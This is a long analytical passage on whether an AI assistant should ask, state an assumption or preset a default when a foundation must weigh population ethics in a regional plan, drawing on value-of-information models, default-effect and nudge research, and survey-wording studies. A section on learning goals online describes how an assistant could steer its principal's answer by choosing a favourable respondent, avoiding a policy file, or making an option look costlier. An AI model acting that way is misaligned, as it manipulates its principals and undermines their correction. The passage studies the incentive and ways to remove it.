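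An answer also has no value if it can't change what happens next. For example, if the foundation is choosing only between Plans A and C, every answer leads to Plan C. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for assistants that act on their own initiative, shows that a question has no positive information value if the answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, what it has authority to do, or the value of its later actions. Authority matters separately from beliefs because an assistant might be almost certain that the board prefers Plan B and still need the board's permission to proceed.

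Many agents ask a question when their confidence falls below a threshold, which ignores how much is at stake (L). Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two guessing games, in which naming the right animal earns 1 point and giving the right medical diagnosis earns 10. At the same level of confidence, a question in the medical game can be worth ten times as much. An agent therefore shouldn't use the same confidence threshold for a spreadsheet of office supplies and a fifty-year plan.

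Whether a question is worth asking also depends on whether the user can correct the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares asking now with acting now and being corrected afterwards. A language model lists and weights hypotheses about what the user wants. It then simulates how a user of each kind would answer a question or react to finished work, and estimates how good the next attempt would be. In a test on ambiguous factual queries, with a language model playing the user, the system asked fewer questions when the user could correct its answers. Its total number of clarifications, including corrections, also fell, while every other method's total rose. The corrections in that test were short messages about short answers, so m was small, but m would be larger for land-use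 maps and budgets for 14 million people.

The assistant can also make side-by-side results more useful by choosing carefully which ones to show. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, studied systems that show a user several products and ask which one they prefer. They proved that, under very general assumptions, the best set of products to recommend is also the best set to ask about. A good set contains options that different kinds of user would want, so the user's pick is useful in itself and also reveals what they value. For the foundation, this favours a table of plans over a table of theories. If five theories of population ethics lead to only two plans, the reader needs only two rows to decide, though showing all five theories may help explain the decision.

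### When an active choice beats a default

The comparison so far has concerned one principal, but a developer has to choose how an assistant treats many, much as an employer chooses one enrolment procedure for all its staff. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) models the employer's choice for the 401(k), a retirement savings account that American employers offer. The employer can enrol workers at some savings rate unless they object, leave them out unless they apply, or require an active choice, in which every worker must state a preference and no option is preset.

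In the model, each worker starts at a default savings rate and has an ideal rate that the employer can't see. Changing the rate takes effort, and the amount varies between periods because some weeks are busier than others. In each period, the worker either makes the change or waits. The loss from waiting grows with the square of the distance between the default and the ideal rate, but waiting can still be sensible because the change may take less effort later.

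The trouble comes from present bias, the tendency to give today's costs extra weight relative to all later costs. In the model, the worker multiplies all future costs and benefits by a factor β, which equals 1 when there is no bias.

Suppose the effort of changing varies between 0.25 and 1.75, with an average of 1, and each period at the wrong rate adds a loss of 0.2. A worker with no present bias changes once the effort falls below about 1.02, which takes two periods on average and gives an expected total loss of 0.82, counting effort and delay. A present-biased worker with β = 0.3 waits for an effort below 0.49, which takes about six periods and gives an expected total loss of 1.43. Requiring an active choice makes both act at once, for an average loss of 1. This helps the present-biased worker and slightly harms the other, who can no longer wait for a convenient moment.

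Carroll and colleagues then work out which arrangement minimises the average loss across all workers. If procrastination is severe, an active choice is always best. If it is moderate, an active choice is best when workers' ideal rates vary widely, and a default in the middle of the range is best when they are similar. If there is little procrastination, the middle default is still best when ideal rates are similar, but a default towards one end of the range is best when they vary widely. With that default, workers whose ideal is at the far end will act immediately, while those near the default can wait.

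Part of this applies to assistants. Principals probably differ a great deal on population weighting, since specialists do, so a single default would suit few of them. They may also procrastinate. A programme officer who reads a stated assumption might plan to raise it at the next board meeting, then put it off until the one after. The effort of switching does not grow over time in the savings model, but it does in a long task, which strengthens the case for requiring a choice at the start. Reminders may not solve the problem. Among the unenrolled workers Carroll and colleagues studied, 3.3 per cent of those who answered a survey about their savings joined the plan within four months, compared with 3.7 per cent of those who didn't answer.

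The model's main assumption fits less well. It is that workers know their own ideal better than the employer does and don't read the default as advice. Carroll and colleagues think this is roughly true of savings rates but false of investments, where many people know little and take the employer's default fund as a recommendation, so there they prefer a well-chosen default. A foundation officer who has never thought about population ethics seems closer to the inexperienced investor than to the worker who knows how much to save. But the usual argument for a default relies on an expert. The employer can ask a financial expert which fund is suitable, whereas the assistant has no comparable authority to consult about population weighting.

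They propose requiring workers to choose a savings rate but giving them a default investment fund that they can change. This may be more useful than either extreme. An assistant could similarly require a choice of population weighting and use a disclosed default for the discount rate, on which Nesje and colleagues found much more agreement. The assistant could also make switching easier, for instance by keeping a plan of each kind usable until the foundation has decided.

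### Comparing losses across moral views

The expected-loss formulas use the same loss, L, for every mistake, so recommending Plan B to a foundation with the average view counts as much as recommending Plan A to one with the total view. If the first mistake is more than two and a third times as bad as the second, Plan A becomes the better default, even though the assistant assigns a 70 per cent probability to the foundation holding the total view.

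We can't easily say whether it is that much worse, because the two views measure value in different units. The average view puts Plan A ahead by 15 points per person, and the total view puts Plan B ahead by 110 million points. Greaves and Ord use a similar pair of populations to show that rescaling one view can reverse the choice for someone who thinks both views equally likely. Such a person would favour Plan A if one point of average wellbeing counts for more than about 7.3 million points of total wellbeing, and Plan B if less. At a rate of one to one, the average view would have almost no influence on the choice. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) considers that implausible, and any other rate arbitrary too.

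Philosophers have proposed several ways to set the rate. One is to give the views equal weight in cases where they agree, such as plans with equal populations. In a region of 10 million people, raising everyone's wellbeing by one point adds 10 million to the total and one to the average. That suggests a rate of 10 million to one, which favours Plan A. Starting from a region of 5 million people would instead suggest a rate of 5 million to one, which favours Plan B.

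Another approach is to stretch each view's scale so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same. With only Plans A and B on the list, this makes the stakes equal, and Plan B wins by 0.7 to 0.3 because the total view is more likely. Adding Plan D, which has 9 million people at wellbeing 60 and is the worst of the three on both views, changes the scaling so that Plan A beats Plan B by 0.79 to 0.775. The foundation's recommendation would therefore depend on whether the assistant had listed a plan that ranks last on both views. Greaves and Ord note this problem, and add that a scale based on all possible options would be hard to define precisely.

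Gustafsson shows that following whichever view is most likely, which would avoid the comparison, can go wrong when the decision-maker is about to learn something. Suppose two views are equally likely, and some news will raise one of them to 60 per cent. The choice will then be between a compromise worth 4 on both views and a partisan option worth 5 on the view that has become likelier and 1 on the other. Anyone who follows the likelier view will take the partisan option whatever the news is. On either view, the expected value of this policy is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, which is less than the 4 from the compromise. Gustafsson also gives a more elaborate case with the same result, in which the available options don't depend on the news.

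The answer to a clarifying question is this kind of news. If the principal hesitantly says "average, I suppose" and the assistant rebuilds everything around the average view, it might do worse on both views than if it had looked for a compromise. Gustafsson finds that using an exchange rate between the views, even an arbitrary one, avoids the problem as long as the rate stays fixed. An assistant that needs such a rate should therefore choose it before asking, tell the principal what it is and keep to it.

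Measuring L in money, as the example does, avoids some of the difficulty because it puts the loss on the same scale as the cost of a question. This is a reasonable way to decide how much of a client's time to use. But what a foundation would pay to avoid the wrong plan depends on its budget and its interest in the matter as well as on how bad the plan would be, and a foundation with no view yet could hardly name a figure.

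### Principals without a view, and people who are not asked

Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both assume that the user has a fixed preference the agent can't see. Asking a question is then like taking a measurement, and e is the measurement error. If Fischhoff and colleagues are right that people often construct a preference when asked for one, there may be no existing preference for the answer to misreport, in which case e has no definite value.

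One repair is to define e as the chance that the answer differs from what the principal would say after proper reflection. The arithmetic stays the same, but e becomes harder to estimate and probably larger, since Caviola and colleagues found that reflection shifted people towards the greater total. This definition can also justify a slower question that helps the principal reflect. Giving the officer a week and a worked comparison of A and B might raise k from 5 to 10 but lower e from 0.2 to 0.05, which would reduce the expected loss from 25 to 15. However, reflection may not lead to a single answer if the order in which the officer considers the arguments affects their conclusion.

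Another difficulty is that the agent in both models counts only the user's gains and losses. The foundation's officer spends the time answering, but the people of the region live with the plan. Suppose the wrong plan would be a loss of only 10 to the officer personally. A silent default then has an expected loss of 3, and a question, at e = 0.1, has an expected loss of 6, so an assistant that served only the officer's convenience would not ask. Counting the stakes for 10 million residents would reverse that result by a wide margin.

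Including those residents in L leaves open whose view p should describe. The officer's answer is evidence of the officer's view, and perhaps the foundation's, but not of the residents' views on a larger population. The assistant could recommend surveying the residents, but the 4 million people who would exist only under Plan B can't be surveyed, and the views disagree partly about whether those people's interests count. A value-of-information calculation can therefore show how best to serve a principal, but it depends on a prior answer to how far the principal is entitled to decide.

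### When the assistant gains by steering the answer

The calculation also assumes that wrong answers are accidental, but an assistant that chooses whom to ask, and how, may be able to influence the answer it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) finds that an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it can have an incentive to steer what it learns.

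Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Being a banker is easy and scores 10, while being a doctor is hard and scores 1. If both parents would give the same answer, the facts already determine the goal, and the child can only discover it. They call such a learning process uninfluenceable. But if the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. A child who wants the highest score will ask the mother.

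They call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. Riggability can lead an agent to accept a sure loss. Suppose asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is the correct goal. The child still asks her, because that scores 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father scores 1. Yet asking the mother is the worse action by the standards of either career. The general theorem is that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its goals would make the best-scoring agent accept a sure loss of this kind. Without relabelling, a riggable process may not cause such a loss.

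The team also trained simple agents in a small grid, with the mother, the father, a pile of money and a stethoscope in different squares. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary agent with one whose goal was set in advance to whatever the mother would say.

When the parents disagreed and the agent knew it, the ordinary agent walked to the mother for an answer it could already predict, then went back for the money. It scored 9.5, while the other agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided them. Until it asked, it could count the money as worth half of 10, so it took the money and credited itself with 4.9, although its true score was −0.1.

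The results were also poor when the process was not riggable. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each career has the same chance whichever parent the agent asks. The agent therefore can't bias the result, but it can still choose the parent who is more convenient to ask. The ordinary agent asked the father, who was closer, and expected 5.2. Judged by the mother's answer, it averaged 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the agent that walked farther to ask her.

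Each of these could arise in the foundation's case. Suppose the assistant is scored on how well its final plan does by the chosen weighting, and good plans are easier to find under the total view because housing is easier to provide than higher living standards. The assistant would then gain by asking a trustee known to favour population growth. If it suspected that an old board policy required the average view, it would gain by not opening the file. Even if it had no preference between the answers, it might ask a junior officer who replies within minutes, even though the decision belongs to the board.

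These results concern an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it, prefers to end up with a goal it can score well on, and can predict how its actions affect the answer. They don't imply that every assistant that asks questions will manipulate people. An assistant whose score did not depend on which weighting the foundation chose would not have that incentive to favour one, although it could still ask the wrong person because doing so was convenient.

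Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under fixed conditions outside the agent's control. They compare three instructions. If the agent is told to pursue the goal that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that goal. If it is told to pursue whatever goal will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the note itself. If it is told to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, writing a note doesn't change the goal. The foundation could approximate this by settling the question's wording and respondents before the assistant starts work, or by having somebody with no stake in the plan ask the question.

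Somebody still has to choose the fixed conditions. The researchers built a walk to the mother into the grid, and so decided that her answer was the right one. The foundation would likewise have to decide whether the director, the board or the residents choose the weighting. Fixed conditions also conflict with correction. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, but a stated assumption is useful only because the principal can change it during the work. An assistant that keeps the choice open to correction can therefore also influence it, for example by making one alternative look more expensive than it is.

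## Experiments on defaults: whether a preset weighting sticks, even when disclosed

A stated assumption protects the foundation only if somebody there corrects it when it is wrong. The expected-loss comparison put the chance of a correction, r, at 0.5, but that figure was invented. For more than twenty years, psychologists and economists have measured something close to r by giving people a preset option, leaving them free to change it, and counting how many do. They call the tendency to end up with the preset option the default effect.

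### An experiment on organ donation

In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined having just moved to a state where people are donors only if they sign up (opt-in), and another to a state where people are donors unless they decline (opt-out). A third group chose with nothing preset (active choice). According to *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021), 82 per cent chose to donate under opt-out, 79 per cent under active choice and 42 per cent under opt-in.

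These figures give a rough estimate of r. Suppose 79 per cent of people would donate when nothing is preset, and nobody changed a preset answer they already agreed with. Then 42 of every 79 willing donors in the opt-in group changed the preset answer, or 53 per cent, as did 18 of every 21 unwilling people in the opt-out group, or 86 per cent. Each group had only about 54 people, so the 86 per cent especially could be far off. Still, people may correct one default much more often than its opposite. With the earlier costs and one wrong answer in ten, stating an assumption beats asking only if r is above 0.83, and an assistant can't easily tell in advance whether people will readily correct the default it has chosen.

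Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found that between 4 and 28 per cent of people had agreed to donate in opt-in countries, while at least 85 per cent counted as having agreed in opt-out countries. The Netherlands sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, and the rate of agreement did not change. The effect on actual donations was much smaller. After allowing for differences such as medical infrastructure, the researchers estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in. Families sometimes object to a donation whatever the register shows. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a later review, concluded that opt-out consent is one factor among many.

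A population weighting could likewise stay in a report without anyone endorsing it. The programme officer may leave the total view in place, and the trustees may then reject Plan B when they see that 10 million residents lose 15 points each. An uncorrected assumption is therefore poor evidence that the principal agrees with it.

### Why people keep a preset option

Effort is the simplest explanation, since keeping a default takes none. But it can't explain much of the gap in the online experiment, where changing the answer took one click. Effort would matter more late in a long task.

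People may also take the default as a recommendation, as Carroll and colleagues think many inexperienced investors do. An officer new to population ethics might do the same, especially if the rest of the assistant's report is competent.

The preset option can also become the reference point for judging the alternatives. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, so they give extra weight to whatever a change would take away. An officer who starts from Plan B sees that switching to Plan A would remove 4 million good lives, while one who starts from Plan A sees that switching to Plan B would make 10 million people worse off, so either plan may look better simply because the officer saw it first.

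The right remedy depends on why the default sticks. Making it easier to switch helps only if effort is the obstacle. If the officer is deferring to the assistant, explaining that the assistant has no expert grounds for its choice would help more. Showing A and B together might prevent either from becoming the reference point.

A preset number can itself influence people's choices. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021) reviews 61 studies, including one in which researchers asked tourists in Indonesia to contribute to conservation. Some tourists filled in a blank space with any amount, while others responded to a proposal of 10,000 rupees. The proposed amount seemed to matter more than whether researchers asked tourists if they agreed or if they disagreed with giving it. An assistant that writes "I have used a critical level of 10, but you can choose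 another" might similarly draw its principal towards 10.

### How large the effect is

In a 2019 meta-analysis, Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, covering 73,675 people, and found an average effect of d = 0.68. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group differ. If half of people would choose an option without the default, an effect of 0.68 would raise that share to about three-quarters.

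White and colleagues point out that effects varied widely around the average, from −0.5, where people chose an option less often when it was the default, to 2. They also cite a vaccination study in which 75 per cent of parents accepted a vaccine for their sons when they had to opt in, but only 52 per cent when vaccination was the default. Jachimowicz and colleagues found stronger effects in consumer choices than in environmental ones, and in studies where people seemed to treat the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. But the differences they examined accounted for less than 7 per cent of the variation. Lemken adds that Jachimowicz and colleagues had to infer the causes afterwards, because the original studies had not investigated them.

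In the organ-donation experiment, active choice produced a result close to that of the opt-out default, but in the studies Lemken reviewed that tested all three arrangements, it tended to come out closer to the default the designers did not want. A developer therefore can't assume that a particular default will produce roughly what people would have chosen for themselves.

The average may also be too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results than null ones. This publication bias caused a dispute in 2022 about nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Nudges include defaults, reminders and simpler information. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, Mertens and colleagues had combined 447 effects of nudges and reported an average d of 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš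 and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with statistical models that estimate how many weak results are missing, and the average fell to 0.04. Another reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), used a different correction, which gave −0.01 according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

After correction, the estimated effect of nudges that only provide information was zero, and the data strongly favoured there being no effect. The evidence was better for nudges that change how options are arranged, the category that includes defaults. Maier and colleagues lowered the average effect for this category from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and the data were about equally likely with and without a real average effect. When they used only the most precise result from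 each study, the estimate was 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely with a real effect as without one. An effect of 0.12 would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50 to about 55 per cent, and an effect of 0.23 would raise it to about 59 per cent.

Neither figure is an estimate for defaults alone, because the category includes other changes. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* also warns that corrections for publication bias produce false estimates when they rest on false assumptions about the amount of bias, and that averaging such different studies is difficult in any case. But recent work has not restored the earlier confidence. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reach a similarly negative conclusion about climate behaviour in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

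The average of 0.68 is probably too high, but some defaults still seem to have large effects. White and colleagues cite a study of new employees in which 86 per cent joined a pension plan when enrolment was automatic and 50 per cent joined when they had to apply. A corrected average near zero would not erase that difference, but it does mean that nobody can infer the strength of a default on population weighting from a meta-analysis.

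### Whether more time helps

The principal may have weeks to consider a fifty-year plan, and default effects seem to be weaker when people take longer to decide. In the first of four experiments, White and colleagues paid 122 people a 10-cent bonus and timed how long they took to decide whether to give it to a children's cancer charity. Half would donate unless they clicked on a smiley face, and half would donate only if they clicked on it. Because slow and fast deciders may differ in other ways, the later experiments controlled the time people had, in some cases allowing only two seconds. Across the experiments, making donation the default clearly increased donations when people decided quickly, but increased them little or not at all when people took longer, even when they did not know that their time was limited.

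Two earlier studies found that time made no difference. White and colleagues think neither tested a short enough decision. In one, on light bulbs, quick deciders took about 20 seconds and slow ones about a minute. In the other, on hotel amenities, both groups took close to five minutes. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review of research on self-regulation, raises a more general objection. It concludes that susceptibility to nudges depends on whether people already wanted the option, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately.

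People who have time to reconsider a default may also not use it. Automatic enrolment had a large effect on new employees, even though they could take months to decide about a pension. The foundation's officer might spend three weeks on the assistant's report but only ten seconds on the sentence about population weighting. If the assistant wants the officer to reconsider the weighting, raising it in a short separate message would probably work better than sending a long report early.

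### Telling people about the default

Much of the research on disclosure began with a worry about public policy. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark", because people who notice an attempt to influence them may resist it. If so, a government would have to choose between an honest default and an effective one. An assistant that wants its principal to be able to overrule it would welcome such resistance.

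In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested whether defaults still influence people's choices when they are disclosed. They used a hypothetical advance directive, a form on which people record what medical treatment they would want if they were dying and unable to speak. The participants were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers, with an average age of about 50. They gave an overall goal for their care and then accepted or refused five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube. The preset answers favoured comfort on half the forms and prolonging life on the other half. Some participants learned about the defaults before filling in the form, and the rest learned afterwards. The explanation described both versions of the form and how to change an answer. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing preset.

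The table shows the percentage of treatment answers that favoured comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| What participants knew when they answered | Comfort preset | Prolonging life preset | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the defaults | 46.9 | 30.2 | 16.7 |
| Told before the first form | 50.7 | 41.2 | 9.5 |
| Told after the first form, answering again on a blank one | 47.3 | 36.3 | 11.0 |

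Disclosing the default in advance reduced the gap by a little over two-fifths. When people learned of the default afterwards and answered again from scratch, about two-thirds of the original gap remained, although the second form had no preset answers and changing an answer took no more effort than repeating it. People probably didn't take the default as a recommendation either, because they were told that other participants had received the opposite one. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the first form may have changed how people thought about the choice. If the assistant's first draft did the same to the foundation's officer, a later chance to reconsider would only partly undo its effect.

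The defaults made no difference to the overall goal. Between 76 and 82 per cent of participants chose comfort in every condition, which suggests that people with a firm view keep to it. But in an earlier study of seriously ill patients completing real directives, defaults strongly affected overall goals too. Loewenstein and colleagues think their highly educated participants may have had more settled preferences. Most officers probably have less settled views on a critical level than those participants had on dying in comfort.

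In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) let laboratory participants give part of a real €10 payment to climate protection, with a default contribution of €8. Some participants read that the default might influence them, some read its purpose, and some read both. The default raised contributions, and none of the messages changed its effect significantly. In a working-paper version, Bruns and colleagues more cautiously called the result for the message about influence "somewhat inconclusive".

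Most later experiments had similar results. In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) found only one study of defaults with real stakes in which disclosure weakened the default. In that study, disclosure reduced the share of people who gave away some of a 50-cent bonus from 62 to 50 per cent. In other experiments, disclosure strengthened the default. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) report this for website defaults in *Transparent by choice*.

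*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough summary. It combines 117 effects, 103 of them concerning defaults, from 23 publications. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d. However, different corrections for publication bias gave estimates from −0.09 to 0.40, and the advantage disappeared when the analysis was limited to studies that included a group with no nudge. The evidence is against disclosure making defaults much less effective, but it leaves open whether disclosure helps a default, weakens it slightly or does nothing.

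### How much protection disclosure gives

The null results may be partly due to many participants never taking in the disclosure. Michaelsen reports that in several studies, about half of participants or fewer could correctly answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In two experiments, roughly a third of people noticed a preselected option without help, and almost 60 per cent noticed it when a message pointed it out. Conversely, 71 per cent of students in another study noticed an undisclosed default. The "disclosed" and "undisclosed" groups in these experiments may therefore have differed much less in awareness of the default than their names suggest.

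Michaelsen also doubts that people in these studies had much reason to resist. The researcher usually set the default and often benefited from it, for instance when the preset option was to answer extra questions without pay. One disclosure told participants that accepting the default would guarantee that the researchers could "accomplish our research objectives". Many participants came from online panels where researchers approve their work and their payment. The stakes were mostly hypothetical or very small, and only two of the studies that Bruns, Fillon and colleagues combined took place outside a laboratory or a website. A trustee who disagrees with an assistant has less reason to be polite and much more at stake.

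Stating the assumption is still useful, because a foundation that doesn't know its report depends on a population weighting can hardly correct that weighting. For such a foundation r is close to zero, and stating the assumption can raise it. In the experiments, even participants who receive no warning can see from the form with preset answers that there is something to choose, so their situation is closer to a stated assumption than to a silent default. The experiments test an additional warning, such as "I chose this weighting myself, and seeing it first may influence you," and suggest that it would often add little.

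Naming the plan that the rival view favours might do more than disclosing the default. Most disclosures in these experiments explained the default or its purpose, so it is still unclear whether people correct a default more often when they see the rival result.

### From pensions to moral weights

The people in these studies were choosing pensions, products, donations or their own medical care, not the weight that a plan gives to millions of people who may never exist. Unlike an employee with the wrong pension, who is worse off and may eventually notice, an officer who keeps the wrong population weighting is barely affected, and no later event would reveal the mistake.

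The difference could make defaults stronger or weaker. If people form their views on population weighting only when somebody asks, as Fischhoff and colleagues' account suggests, a preset answer has more room to influence them. The advance-directive experiment also fits this, since defaults changed the more specific answers but not the overall goals. But some principals will have strong moral or religious convictions about having children, and they may immediately reject a preset they dislike. If *Emotion Beyond Bias* is right that a default works mainly on people who already wanted the option, a default favouring the total view would be unlikely to sway a principal strongly opposed to it, but would easily sway one who vaguely leaned towards it.

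Organisations may also behave differently from individuals. Several trustees could read the same assumption, and one objection might be enough to have it reconsidered, but each trustee might also think someone else had checked it. Requiring them to choose would avoid both the preset and the uncertainty about who has noticed it, though the wording of the question could still steer the answer.

### When the chooser is an AI agent

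The foundation might have its own AI agent review the plan, and that agent would then have to notice and correct the assumption. An assistant also encounters defaults in its own work, such as the total objective built into DICE.

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, compared language models with people in a game. Each player chose one of several baskets containing prizes of different values, and could spend points to see how many of a given prize a basket held. In half the games, the player could accept a default basket at the start, which was the one with the most prizes regardless of their value. People ended up with that basket in 51 per cent of games without the offer and 88 per cent with it. With the offer, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose the default basket almost every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about as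 often as people did.

Accepting the default was usually sensible. GPT-4o Mini's average score rose from 143 points to 180 when it was offered the default, and perfect play would have earned about 184. But the most compliant models also accepted the default when another basket was better. These models are now old, and a basket game has a correct answer, unlike a choice between the total and average views.

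Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had newer models, including GPT-5.4, play two games, and varied one sentence of the instructions. In one game, four players each took between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource that they could exhaust. In the other, each contributed between 0 and 30 tokens to a project that would fail if the total fell short. The researchers measured how much presetting a number raised the probability that a model would choose it, on a scale where 0 means no increase and 1 means the model went from never choosing it to always choosing it.

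| How the sentence presented the number | Taking tokens | Contributing tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preselected, but open to change | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pre-filled, to keep or replace | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default, with freedom to pick any number | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Suggested by the system | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Individual models changed more than these averages did. When the preset was 26 tokens, an amount no standard analysis of the game recommends, GPT-5.4 chose it with a probability of 27 per cent if it was described as preselected and 88 per cent if it was described as pre-filled. Emphasising the freedom to choose reduced the default's effect on average, but GPT-5.1 still chose 26 with a probability of 97 per cent. GPT-5.4 also followed defaults readily when taking tokens but hardly at all when contributing them, so a test in one setting would have been a poor guide to its behaviour in the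 other.

Limiting the choice to three numbers instead of 31 weakened the default's effect in both games. This might be a reason to ask an agent to choose among a few named views rather than give it a preset critical level to adjust. However, Montero-Porras and colleagues turned off the GPT models' step-by-step reasoning and recorded a single decision, whereas a reviewing agent could think for longer and consult the foundation's policies.

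If the results carry over at all, the planning assistant's phrasing could determine whether the foundation's agent keeps or corrects the total view. The staff might then receive a plan that two AI systems had approved, without anyone on the staff having considered how to count the extra 4 million people.

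## Survey experiments: how wording and answer lists shape views about future people

When the assistant asks the foundation's officer instead of setting a default, it still chooses the question's wording and the list of answers. Researchers have surveyed the public about future people for more than thirty years, and modest changes to their questions have often produced quite different opinions.

### Lives saved now and lives saved later

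*Discounting Human Lives* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1991) reported telephone surveys of about 1,000 households in Maryland and 600 in the Washington area. Respondents chose between two government programmes that cost the same, with enough money for only one. In a typical version, one programme would save 100 people from dying of pollution this year and the other would save 200 people fifty years from now. By varying the numbers and dates, the researchers could estimate how many future lives people would accept in place of one life today.

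The answers implied that people discounted future lives heavily, at an average rate of about 8 per cent a year over 25 years, 6 per cent over 50 and 3 per cent over 100. At those rates, one life today is worth about 7 lives in 25 years and nearly 20 lives in 50 or 100 years. Many people would not trade present lives for future ones at all. In the Washington survey, the share choosing to save lives now stayed at about 44 per cent even as the number of people who could instead be saved in 50 years rose from 1,000 to 15,000.

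The researchers asked some of these people for their reasons. Of the Maryland respondents who chose the present both times, 47 per cent said that "lives in the future will be saved some other way". They may have cared about future people just as much but doubted that those people would need the programme. Excluding respondents who gave this reason lowered the average discount rates only to 6.5 per cent over 25 years and 2.7 per cent over a hundred, so optimism about technology can't explain all of the discounting. But respondents also mentioned uncertainty about the future, which, like optimism about technology, is a prediction about what will happen.

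Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes discounting an outcome because it will bring less wellbeing from discounting the wellbeing itself. To set δ, the rate of pure time preference, an assistant needs to know how much people discount wellbeing itself. But people's choices between programmes also depend on their guesses about medicine, pollution and whether government promises will last fifty years.

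In 2003, Frederick put several versions of the life-saving question to 401 people. The implied preferences varied greatly, and in many versions people showed no preference for present generations over future ones. Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues report in *How to measure discount rates?* that Frederick compared seven methods, including choice and matching. In a choice question, people pick between two options, as in the telephone surveys. In a matching question, they fill in a blank, such as the number of lives saved in fifty years that would be as good as 100 saved now.

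People discounted future lives less when they filled in a blank than when they chose between given options. Frederick suspected that people offered a choice between 100 lives now and a larger number later take it as a hint that later lives ought to count for less, "otherwise, why would the experimenter be asking the question". Similarly, if the assistant asks the foundation's officer whether extra people should count, the officer could infer that there is some doubt about it.

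Hardisty and colleagues compared three ways of asking people to weigh money now against money later. They asked people to imagine that their city would pay each citizen $300 now or more later, and analysed the 316 who passed an attention check. At the median discount rate, $300 now was worth about $520 in a year when people filled in a blank, about $780 when they worked through a fixed list of choices, and about $1,070 when a program adjusted each choice to their earlier answers. Under another standard discounting formula, however, the fixed list gave a lower median rate than the blank.

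Matching avoids suggesting an amount, but it isn't clearly better. Participants found choices easier to understand than matching questions, and their choices better predicted whether they smoked. An officer who has never heard of a critical level would probably find it even harder to fill in a blank asking for one.

### Whether a happy life is a reason to create someone

The life-saving surveys are about when people benefit, whereas population weighting is about whether it is better for additional people to exist. Many philosophers are drawn to the procreation asymmetry, the view that the prospect of a miserable life is a reason not to create a child, but the prospect of a happy life is no reason to create one. Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, tested whether the public shares this view.

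In two online surveys, participants read about a happy couple with two children, deciding whether to have a third. One survey asked whether various facts counted morally in favour of having the child, counted against it or were irrelevant. The other used a nine-point scale. Spears excluded about a tenth of participants because their answers seemed perverse, such as counting a happy life against having the child. That left 232 people in the first survey and 186 in the second. In both, about 74 per cent thought a very happy life counted in favour of having the child and a very unhappy one counted against it. Only 12.5 per cent in the first survey and 15.1 per cent in the second gave answers that fitted the asymmetry.

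Switching to the nine-point scale barely changed the results, but the order in which people saw the two lives had a larger effect. In the three-answer survey, 80 per cent of people who saw the unhappy life first said that both lives mattered, compared with 68 per cent of those who saw the happy life first. Spears thinks that judging the unhappy life first encouraged people to compare the two cases before deciding that happiness was irrelevant.

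A third survey produced a much larger change. Spears described the child's life only by its step on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best, and showed each participant a single step. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, points out that at most about 47 per cent of participants counted even a life on the top step in favour of having the child. In the earlier surveys, almost 80 per cent counted a happy life in favour.

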